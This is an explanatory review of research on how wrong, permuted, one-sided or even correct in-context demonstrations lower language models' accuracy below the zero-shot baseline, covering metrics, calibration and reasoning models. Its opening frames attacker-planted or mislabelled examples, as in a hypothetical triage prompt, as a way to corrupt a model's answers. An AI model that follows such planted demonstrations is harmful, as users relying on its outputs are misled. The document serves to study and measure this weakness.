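# How harmful in-context demonstrations can push a language model below its zero-shot performance, and why this is a safety concern

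## Demonstrations, the zero-shot baseline and what counts as harm

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using its prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Many prompts contain demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with answers for the model to imitate. Imitation usually helps, but a model will also imitate examples that are wrong, misleading or planted by an attacker, and it may then do worse than with no examples at all. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a busy nurse marks a non-urgent case as urgent in one of the examples, making the model's triage recommendations unreliable.

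### Prompts with and without demonstrations

The usual vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives only an instruction and a question. One-shot adds one demonstration, and few-shot adds as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same division, though researchers now call a prompt few-shot when it has far fewer than ten demonstrations.

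Here is a zero-shot prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a piece of text is favourable:

```
Classify each review as Positive or Negative.
Review: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

And here is the same question with two demonstrations, borrowed from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*:

```
Classify each review as Positive or Negative.
Review: Subpar acting.
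Sentiment: Negative
Review: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive
Review: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

Either way, the model has to continue the text after the last "Sentiment:". Writing "Positive" after "Subpar acting." would make that demonstration false. Swapping both answers would give permuted labels, where the errors follow a consistent rule.

GPT-3 and the other models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state (12,288 numbers in GPT-3). The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer adds something to them. Each layer contains attention heads, 96 per layer in GPT-3. A head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, and copies a weighted mix of information from them into the current token's hidden state. The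 rest of the layer works on each token separately, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only through attention. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For a classification task, researchers commonly compare the probabilities of the label words, here "Positive" and "Negative", and take the more probable one as the model's answer.

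### The zero-shot gap

To find out whether a set of demonstrations did harm, one can run the same model on the same inputs with and without them and subtract:

$$\text{zero-shot gap} = \text{accuracy with demonstrations} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}$$

Demonstrations are harmful when the gap is negative. The definition does not mention whether their answers are true.

In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 100 reviews, half of them positive. It gets 70 right zero-shot and 85 right with correct demonstrations. With two sets of false demonstrations, A and B, it gets 75 right with A and 55 with B.

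| Prompt (invented figures) | Right out of 100 | Zero-shot gap | Change from correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 70 | 0 | −15 |
| Correct demonstrations | 85 | +15 | 0 |
| False set A | 75 | +5 | −10 |
| False set B | 55 | −15 | −30 |

Both false sets give lower accuracy than correct demonstrations, but only set B is harmful. A user who supplied set A would have done better to check the labels, but is still better off than one who supplied no demonstrations.

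Real experiments have also produced sets like A. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared no demonstrations, correct ones and ones with wrong labels on classification and multiple-choice tasks. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, making every label wrong lowered the classification score by nearly 10 points, but the score was still significantly better than with no demonstrations. Being false and being harmful are different properties, so a study has to report zero-shot accuracy for readers to tell whether its false demonstrations were also harmful.

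Many studies lead with the other comparison. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reports an "accuracy gap", which is accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with incorrect ones. This measure suits the paper's purpose of finding out how a model processes false labels, and the paper also plots the zero-shot baseline. But the accuracy gap alone could describe either set A or set B.

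Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, did build zero-shot accuracy into their measure, the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{GT} - y_{RL}}{y_{GT} - y_{\emptyset}}$$

Here $y_{GT}$ is accuracy with correct labels, $y_{RL}$ accuracy with random labels and $y_{\emptyset}$ zero-shot accuracy. The ratio is the accuracy lost by using random labels, as a share of the accuracy that correct demonstrations gained over zero-shot. If set A replaced the demonstrations with random labels, the ratio would be 10/15, or about 0.67. Set B would give 30/15, or 2, but Kim and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0 and 1, so set B scores 1. A set that left the model at exactly 70 would also score 1. GLER was meant for comparing the influence of labels across tasks, and it cannot distinguish demonstrations that stop helping from demonstrations that lower accuracy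 below zero-shot.

The zero-shot gap is an average, so a gap of −15 could mean that the demonstrations spoiled 15 answers, or that they spoiled 25 and repaired 10. (Wynn and colleagues use a per-input version, the loss with context minus the zero-shot loss on the same question.) The gap can also change a lot with the set of demonstrations used. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The model scored 0.877 zero-shot, 0.695 with one demonstration, 0.820 with two and 0.704 with three. All three gaps are negative, but one is −0.06 and the others are about −0.18. The paper attributes this variation to the particular demonstrations rather than to their number.

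### Chance level

Uniform random guessing is a third reference point. It averages 50 correct answers out of 100 with two equally common labels, and about 17 with six. Set B, at 55, therefore removes most of the model's zero-shot advantage over chance. Accuracy can also fall below chance. On a two-label task, a model that followed permuted labels perfectly would score 0, while one whose answers had merely become random would stay near 50.

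Chance-level accuracy also limits how much harm a study can detect. Kim and colleagues measured how steeply accuracy falls as the share of correct labels falls, and found that the slope was shallow mostly on tasks where the model barely beat guessing. Accuracy on such a task has little room to fall, so a small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

Small test sets make it harder to tell whether a model beats chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, point out that researchers often try many sets of demonstrations on the same small test set and keep the best. They propose comparing that result with the expected best score of equally many random guessers. With ten guessers and 100 two-way questions, this baseline is about 58 correct answers, not 50. Across 16 tasks, more than 20% of the few-shot results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat this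 stricter baseline. The same selection distorts comparisons with zero-shot performance. Subtracting a single zero-shot run from the best of twenty demonstration sets makes demonstrations look more helpful than they typically are.

### Prompt wording

The subtraction isolates the effect of the demonstrations only if the two prompts are otherwise alike. Wynn and colleagues use similar prompts. On a news-classification task, both prompts give the same instruction and the same list of four possible topics, and the one with demonstrations adds only an introductory sentence and the examples.

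Even so, examples also show the model what form a reply should take, which a bare instruction may not. Brown and colleagues call zero-shot "unfairly hard" in some cases for this reason. Someone asked for a table of 200-metre world records, for example, would not know which columns to include. Min and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's zero-shot capacity from the accuracy that a naive zero-shot prompt brings out. They got close to ordinary few-shot performance by pairing unlabelled inputs with random labels, which keeps the format but teaches nothing reliable about the task. So a large positive gap may only show that the zero-shot prompt was poor. A poor prompt also lowers the baseline against which demonstrations are measured, which hides harm.

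Memorisation, by contrast, raises the zero-shot baseline. Wynn and colleagues found that, with the original labels, zero-shot accuracy often matched or beat accuracy with correct demonstrations, and concluded that their models had memorised the public datasets during training. That conclusion is a little hasty, since an easy task could produce the same pattern. They replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone", and explained what each word meant in the instructions for both the zero-shot prompt and the prompt with demonstrations.

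Small formatting details can also change few-shot accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites measurements by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle formatting changes to few-shot prompts moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread across 53 tasks was 56 points but the median was only 6.4, so the extremes are not typical. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has no such separator, so this choice can change the few-shot score without changing the zero-shot baseline.

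Researchers dispute how far this variation reflects a weakness in the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the variation to scoring methods, particularly rigid answer matching and comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. Accuracy varied much less when another language model judged whether the replies were right. If that is correct, newer models are less sensitive to prompt wording than older results suggest. It also raises doubts about the older experiments on false demonstrations, because Min and colleagues and Halawi and colleagues both scored answers by label probabilities. The wording of the questions also affects scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam,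 although the ranking of the models largely held. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable zero-shot gap, which is a difference between two scores and holds only for the wording used to measure it.

### Label bias and contextual calibration

Label bias is a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the input. Zhao and colleagues identified three sources of it in GPT-3, which favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. With one negative and one positive demonstration, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 88.5% accuracy on movie reviews, but simply reversing their order lowered this to 51.3%.

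Comparing performance with the zero-shot baseline does not cancel out these biases. Label frequency and position can bias the model only when the prompt contains demonstrations, but the bias toward common words also affects zero-shot answers. On a topic task with 14 equally frequent classes, GPT-3 without demonstrations answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues propose contextual calibration, which estimates the tilt and corrects for it. They keep the prompt but replace the test input with a content-free string such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With the two film-review demonstrations above, in a prompt without the instruction line, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". For each real input, the method divides each label's probability by its content-free probability and picks the label with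 the larger result. Suppose a review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". The uncalibrated answer is "Positive", but the calibrated scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer becomes "Negative". With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

The procedure needs no labelled data. In practice Zhao and colleagues average over three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. Because the tilt depends on the prompt, the zero-shot prompt and the prompt with demonstrations each need their own correction. (The name invites confusion with statistical calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.)

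Calibration can turn an apparent harm from demonstrations into a gain. On the 14-class topic task, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 36.0% zero-shot and 25.9% with one demonstration, a drop of 10 points. After calibration, it scored 38.7% zero-shot and 61.6% with one demonstration, a gain of 23 points. On a news-topic task, calibration only reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6. Zhao and colleagues attribute such one-shot drops to the model repeating the label of its only example, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the task.

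*Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that contextual calibration can fail because "N/A" is not always free of content. When a task asks whether one text follows from another and both slots contain "N/A", the texts match, so the model favours "entailment" and the correction adds its own bias. Halawi and colleagues don't use dummy inputs. For a two-label task, they count an answer as right when the true label's probability is higher than its median over the dataset, which requires a balanced dataset and many test inputs at once. Their "calibrated accuracy" is therefore not quite what Zhao and colleagues measured.

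Calibration also cannot correct the order in which a model ranks reviews from negative to positive, because it rescales the probabilities for every input by the same factors. If permuted demonstrations have led a model to give bad reviews a higher probability of "Positive" than good ones, the bad reviews will still rank higher after calibration.

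## What wrong labels do to a model's answers

Two papers from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about whether the labels in demonstrations have to be right. Later studies made every label wrong and found that the damage varies with the model's size, its training and the number of demonstrations.

### The dispute of 2022

Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Replacing each demonstration's correct label with a random one mostly lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

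Labels drawn at random are sometimes right, about half the time on a two-label task, so the researchers also tested demonstrations with every label wrong. With these, MetaICL, a small model with extra training in using demonstrations, kept 92% of the gain over zero-shot that correct demonstrations had given it on classification, and all of the gain on multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice. It lost more on classification but stayed above its zero-shot baseline.

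Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and what form an answer takes. In their tests, changing the inputs lowered scores more than changing the labels. When they replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences from a news corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups, and GPT-J scored below zero-shot on multiple choice.

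*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* repeated the label experiment on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. On average, each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points, so accuracy was about 31 points lower when every label was wrong than when every label was correct. For individual datasets, the drop per percentage point ranged from slightly below zero, meaning that accuracy rose a little, to 0.815 points on a hate-speech dataset.

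The table gives some of the GPT-J results. For the "shuffled" column, the researchers reassigned the 16 correct labels among the same 16 inputs, so each label appears as often as before. The last row averages the paper's figures for 16 datasets. It leaves out the seventeenth because the figures printed for it duplicate another dataset's, apparently by mistake.

| GPT-J accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
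|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SICK) | 30.5 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 41.6 | 62.2 | 56.7 | 43.5 | 30.6 |

Demonstrations with all-wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy below zero-shot on 12 of the 16 datasets, and GPT-NeoX's on 9 of 17. They still helped on a few tasks, such as SICK. Random labels did less harm. They cancelled nearly all the benefit of demonstrations, leaving GPT-J's average accuracy close to zero-shot, though it fell below zero-shot on 7 of the 16 datasets.

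Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of datasets. Min and colleagues made every label wrong on only five classification datasets. In the reply, GPT-J still beat its zero-shot accuracy on four datasets, and three of those are among the five. The two papers also scored answers differently. The reply's main results use the "direct" method, which compares the probabilities of the labels after the input. For classification, Min and colleagues' all-wrong test used the "channel" method, which compares the probabilities of the input text after each label. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that the channel method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

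Another difference is that Min and colleagues reported F1 for classification, while the reply mainly used accuracy. All-wrong labels took GPT-J below zero-shot on 12 of the 16 datasets by either metric, but not the same 12. On RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6% while F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.39.

The hate-speech result needs careful interpretation because the dataset is imbalanced. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy was 89.5%, but its F1 was 0.47, which is what a model gets by always giving the more common label. If every demonstration label is wrong, the rare label becomes the more common one in the prompt, and a model that favours frequent labels will switch to it. Shuffling the labels keeps the original majority, and accuracy stayed at 87.7%, though this isn't a clean comparison because shuffling an imbalanced dataset also leaves most labels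 correct by chance. When the researchers balanced the demonstration labels for the imbalanced datasets, the average slope was still 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, so label frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

The reply also found that contextual calibration and more detailed task descriptions made models less sensitive to wrong labels, generally without lowering accuracy, while more demonstrations made them more sensitive. Min and colleagues accept part of the criticism. In their limitations section, they cite the reply and mention that random labels lowered GPT-J's score on the financial dataset by nearly 14 points. The claim that labels barely matter holds for some averages, but it can't be relied on for any particular task.

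### Permuted labels and model size

With two labels, making every label wrong is the same as permuting them, since "Positive" can only become "Negative". A model might ignore the reversed examples, or it might learn and apply the reversed rule. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested which happens in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They permuted the labels in the demonstrations ("flipped" them, in the paper's wording) but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its accuracy, while one that applies the reversed rule falls below chance, towards 0%. Because models also make ordinary mistakes, one with 80% accuracy on correct labels would get 20% if it reversed all its answers.

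The experiments used six two-label tasks with 100 test inputs each. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, 16 per label. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and Google (PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Smaller models lost little accuracy and often stayed at or above chance even when every label was wrong. GPT-3 did not fall below chance at any size. But text-davinci-002, the strongest InstructGPT model in the test, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped labels, and PaLM fell as low as 31%.

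The paper compares these scores with chance and with correct labels, not with a zero-shot run. A model as good as text-davinci-002 would hardly score below 22.5% zero-shot on two-label tasks, so the demonstrations almost certainly lowered its accuracy. For the smaller models, the results show only that accuracy was lower than with correct labels.

GPT-J's film-review result in the table above shows that a score near 50% can have a simple cause. Its accuracy of 49.4% came with an F1 of 0.34, about what a model gets by giving every review the same label. GPT-J had not learned the reversed rule, but its answers no longer separated good reviews from bad ones. (Halawi and colleagues also used permuted labels, to trace the error through a model's layers.)

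*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* treats the reversal as an ability that emerges with scale, because the model sets aside what it learned in training and picks up a new rule from the prompt. The researchers also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", and larger models again did much better than smaller ones. The same ability is a weakness when examples are wrong or planted, because a model that learns new rules well from its prompt will also learn bad ones.

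### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Instruction tuning means training a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. In the same study, Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, stayed at or above chance at every size, even with every label permuted. The training had not made the model worse at learning from examples in general, since the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the ordinary PaLM of that size by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The researchers conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's tendency to learn rules from the prompt, but strengthens its tendency to rely on the label words' normal meanings more.

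Instruction tuning doesn't protect every model from wrong labels. The InstructGPT models were also trained to follow instructions, and text-davinci-002 was among the models that reversed their answers most. It is unclear why it differed from Flan-PaLM, because too little is public about how OpenAI trained it.

Symbol tuning, another form of training, removes much of Flan-PaLM's resistance. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out the task from the examples alone. This raised accuracy with ordinary, meaningful labels by about 1 to 4 points in the larger models but lowered it by 6 to 7 points in the 8-billion-parameter model.

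Wei, Hou and colleagues permuted the labels both in the examples and in the scoring, so a high score means the model followed the reversed examples. The earlier study scored answers the opposite way. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance, which means it mostly kept giving the true answers. Symbol tuning raised the scores by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the largest. On average, this brought them to about chance, and on some datasets well above it.

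On a two-label task, a 34-point gain in following reversed labels means a 34-point loss in true accuracy. Symbol tuning therefore made the larger models better at using good examples but much more vulnerable to bad ones. The results are compared with chance and with the models before symbol tuning, so they do not show how far accuracy ended up from the zero-shot baseline.

### Small open models in 2025

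*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested permuted labels on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The prompts contained one, two, four or eight demonstrations. On tasks with more than two labels, the labels were rotated, so that "World" news became "Sports", "Sports" became "Business" and so on. The paper gives zero-shot accuracy for every model and task.

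Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy zero-shot, 79.3% with eight correct demonstrations and 52.8% with eight permuted ones. Across all models and tasks, eight permuted demonstrations lowered accuracy below zero-shot in 51 of 64 cases, and a single permuted demonstration did so in 28.

The 13 exceptions at eight demonstrations all had low zero-shot accuracy, at 65.2% or less. Five of them were on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% on QQP without demonstrations and 71.6% with eight permuted ones. A model can still learn how to use the labels from examples that are labeled wrongly, and here that benefit seems to have outweighed the harm from the errors.

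These accuracies leave out replies that matched no label, which inflates some baselines. Without demonstrations, 12% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies on one film-review dataset and 13% on news topics matched no label. Counting those replies as mistakes lowers its zero-shot accuracy from 92.4% to about 81% on the reviews and from 76.0% to about 66% on the news. Both are still far above the 48.4% and 43.9% it scored with permuted labels.

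The three Gemma models allow a comparison of sizes within one family. The figures below are averages over the eight tasks, with eight demonstrations in each prompt.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Correct labels (%) | Permuted labels (%) | Zero-shot gap with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.3 | 66.9 | 51.5 | +8.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.7 | 79.5 | 67.4 | −7.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.1 | 84.4 | 59.6 | −21.5 |

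The smallest model did so badly without examples that even permuted ones helped it, which explains some of the trend. But the largest model also lost the most accuracy when correct labels were replaced with permuted ones: 24.8 points, compared with 12.1 for the middle model and 15.4 for the smallest. With permuted labels, the largest model was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model. This fits the earlier finding that larger models follow permuted labels more closely, though the comparison covers only three models.

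The study also tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning. With eight permuted demonstrations, the tuned version averaged 52.8% accuracy and the untuned version 47.2%. But the tuned version started from a higher zero-shot accuracy, and both versions dropped by about 16 or 17 points, so by that measure instruction tuning did not protect Llama.

Krishna Kumar draws a different conclusion, that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels, and rests it on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The formula for this rate counts the answers that match both the true label and the label that the permuted demonstrations call for:

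$$\text{override rate} = P\,(\text{answer} = \text{true label and answer} = \text{permuted label})$$

Under a complete permutation, the true label and the permuted label always differ. If a review is positive, the true label is "POS" and the permuted one is "NEG", so no answer can match both. The rate would be zero even for a model that had learned the reversed rule perfectly, so a zero rate is not evidence that models can't learn the rule.

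The paper has a better measure, prompt alignment, which is the share of answers that match the permuted rule. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prompt alignment was 52.6%. Because the task has only two labels, this is just 100% minus the model's 47.4% accuracy. The untuned Llama followed the reversed rule on about 63% of the same reviews.

On the four-topic news task, 43.9% of the tuned model's answers were right and 20.8% matched the rotated labels. The remaining 35% or so matched neither, so most of the errors came from confusion rather than from following the rotation.

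The figures do support the weaker claim that no model came close to a complete reversal with eight demonstrations. It is unclear whether more demonstrations would produce one. In most cases accuracy was still falling between four and eight demonstrations, and the prompts in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* contained 32.

### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a cruder bad prompt, in which all eight demonstrations have the same label. The six models had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. In the main task, the model reads a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answers "dog" or "cat". After eight demonstrations labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% after a balanced mixture of labels. Zero-shot accuracy was 90% to 100%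 for Pythia, Llama and the largest Qwen model.

The figures of 0 to 12% overstate the overall drop in accuracy, because they cover only the inputs whose true label is missing from the demonstrations. A model that always answers "cat" gets all the cats right, so its accuracy over both animals would be about 50%. That is chance level, and at least 40 points below the reported zero-shot scores. It is also unclear from the paper whether "cat" was the wrong label for the example inputs. Eight correctly labelled cats would make the prompt equally one-sided.

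The effect also appeared with four possible animals. Accuracy across three models was 80 to 95% zero-shot, but fell to 0% on the inputs tested after eight demonstrations that all gave the same wrong answer. Random labels gave 45 to 73%, below both the zero-shot scores and the 78 to 92% with balanced labels. Liu contrasts the collapse under a single label with the mild effect of random labels that Min and colleagues reported, but random labels were clearly harmful in this experiment too.

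Much of the collapse looks like the label bias that contextual calibration was designed to correct. On the two-animal task, calibration raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy from 0% to 60%. Correcting only the last demonstration, just before the question, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while correcting only the first changed nothing.

Liu proposes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of permitted answers. To test this, Liu used five nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). The models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to these five words and less than 0.2% to the right answer. The high probability of the nonsense labels fits the proposal. The low probability of the right answer is weaker evidence, because on the four-animal task it was already 0.2% or less zero-shot. The models had scored 80 to 95% on that task only because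 the scoring compared the candidate labels with each other, however improbable they all were. It is therefore unclear whether the nonsense labels suppressed an answer that the models would otherwise have given.

When Liu gave two instruction-tuned models plain text prompts, they scored 52 to 87 points higher with balanced demonstrations than with one-label demonstrations. Putting the prompt into the chat format that such models normally receive reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With the same change, a Qwen model did better with one-label demonstrations than with balanced ones, so the chat format may not help every model.

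### Frontier models

None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026. Their largest models, such as text-davinci-002 and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, date from 2022, and the two recent studies stop at 8 and 12 billion parameters. The older results don't clearly predict how a current model would behave, since it is both large and heavily trained to follow instructions. Larger models followed permuted labels more closely. Instruction tuning kept Flan-PaLM from falling below chance, but text-davinci-002 fell well below it. A current model might also notice that the examples are wrong and tell the user, which a test that only compares the probabilities of fixed labels could not detect.

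## When correct demonstrations also lower performance

A demonstration with a correct answer, and even sound reasoning, can still lower a model's performance below its zero-shot baseline. Checking every label in a prompt and removing the false demonstrations would therefore leave some harmful ones in place.

### Losses on reasoning tasks

Some of the largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models demonstrations with full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. For each test question, they retrieved the worked examples with the most similar questions from a bank of 114,000. The test questions came from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

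All five models did worse with demonstrations than without on both tests, and the losses grew as the number of demonstrations increased.

| Loss of accuracy compared with zero-shot | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% | 4–8% |

It is unclear from the paper's text whether these losses are percentage points or shares of the zero-shot score. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the five models, scored 42% on AIME zero-shot. A 16% loss would leave it at 26% if the loss is in percentage points, or about 35% if it is a share of the zero-shot score. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a loss of 6 points would amount to about two problems. But all the models lost accuracy on both tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

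Two of the models lost accuracy even though their training data included DeepSeek-R1 traces in the same style as the demonstrations.

Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy on very easy tasks. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) describe a penalty shoot-out in words and ask the model who won. Some versions change the rules, for example by awarding a point for each miss. Across 14 models and seven sets of rules, average accuracy was 94.6% zero-shot and 81.8% with three correct demonstrations. A passage in the appendix gives the average loss as 9 points, but the scores for individual models support the larger loss of 12.8 points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount under the ordinary rules of football, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the strange rules were not the main cause.

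Some of the loss may reflect harder questions, because the few-shot questions came from the half of the prompts that the fewest models had answered correctly zero-shot. That doesn't explain the loss well for the two reasoning models in the study. Both got every zero-shot question right, but their average with demonstrations was between 91% and 99%, depending on the rules. Albright and colleagues are unsure why, and suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the question-and-answer format. If the sample answers gave only the winner, the models may also have imitated them and skipped the counting.

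The losses are much smaller on ordinary mathematics problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested recent open models on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). With eight worked solutions in the prompt, the stronger models mostly scored about the same as zero-shot or slightly worse, and this held for several methods of selecting the examples.

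A scoring error in standard evaluations had made worked solutions look more useful than they were. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, but common scoring scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the reply. Models that had seen worked solutions copied their format, so the scripts could find the answer. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, zero-shot prompts did best.

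On GSM8K, adding demonstrations corrected 92 of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but made 91 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of one question over zero-shot. Another 91 questions were wrong both with and without demonstrations. Some of these changes may be chance effects of a different prompt, but a user who needed one of the 91 newly wrong answers was still worse off.

Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models mostly ignore worked solutions. When they replaced half the words in the solutions with "XXX", shuffled the words or replaced them all, accuracy usually changed little, especially for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The models that Wang and colleagues tested can't have mostly ignored the solutions, because their accuracy fell too far. The two studies differ in that Wang and colleagues used reasoning models, AIME problems, which are harder than most GSM8K problems, and demonstrations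 that each closely resembled the test question. Cheng and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1's traces as demonstrations for Qwen2.5 models, which are not reasoning models. These traces generally worked better than the traditional solutions but seldom beat zero-shot.

### Copying and failed transfer

Wang and colleagues propose two causes for the losses. A model may mistake a similar-looking problem for the same problem and copy steps that don't apply. It may also fail to pick out the useful method in a demonstration and apply it to the new question.

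One of their physics cases shows the second cause. The demonstration calculates how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. It finds the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthens it to allow for time dilation (a moving clock runs slow) and multiplies by the particle's speed. The test question needed the same three steps, but the model left out time dilation, so the distance it calculated was too short.

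Wang and colleagues' main example of copying is less convincing. The demonstration arranges the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question is about numbers that use the same digits and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. They present this as a mistake copied from the demonstration.

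But this conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once, as in the AIME problem. A number is divisible by 11 when the two sums of its alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference between the sums must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four digits that add up to 7, but the four smallest add up to 10, so the two sums must be equal. The model may have made a mistake elsewhere, for example by forgetting that the last digit must be even, but this step is not evidence of harmful copying.

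A better example is a problem about choosing from a row of 16 chairs, where two neighbouring chairs are allowed but three consecutive ones are not. The model instead applied a stricter rule from a demonstration, which forbade adjacent pairs. Wang and colleagues classify this as failed transfer, but it looks at least as much like copying.

These are a few selected cases, so they do not show how much of the lost accuracy each cause explains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the prompts may also confuse a model. The AIME demonstrations averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning each, so three of them put about 18,000 tokens before the question. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of copying.

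Their first repair is two-step inference. Normally a reasoning model has the demonstrations $D$ in its prompt both while it writes its trace $z$ and while it produces its answer $y$ to the question $x$:

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

In two-step inference, the model writes the trace as before, then answers from the question and its trace alone, with the demonstrations deleted. This replaces the last term with $p(y \mid x, z)$. In tests on two models with one demonstration, this method recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not reach the zero-shot baseline. That makes sense if the trace already contains a copied mistake, since deleting the demonstrations afterwards can't remove it.

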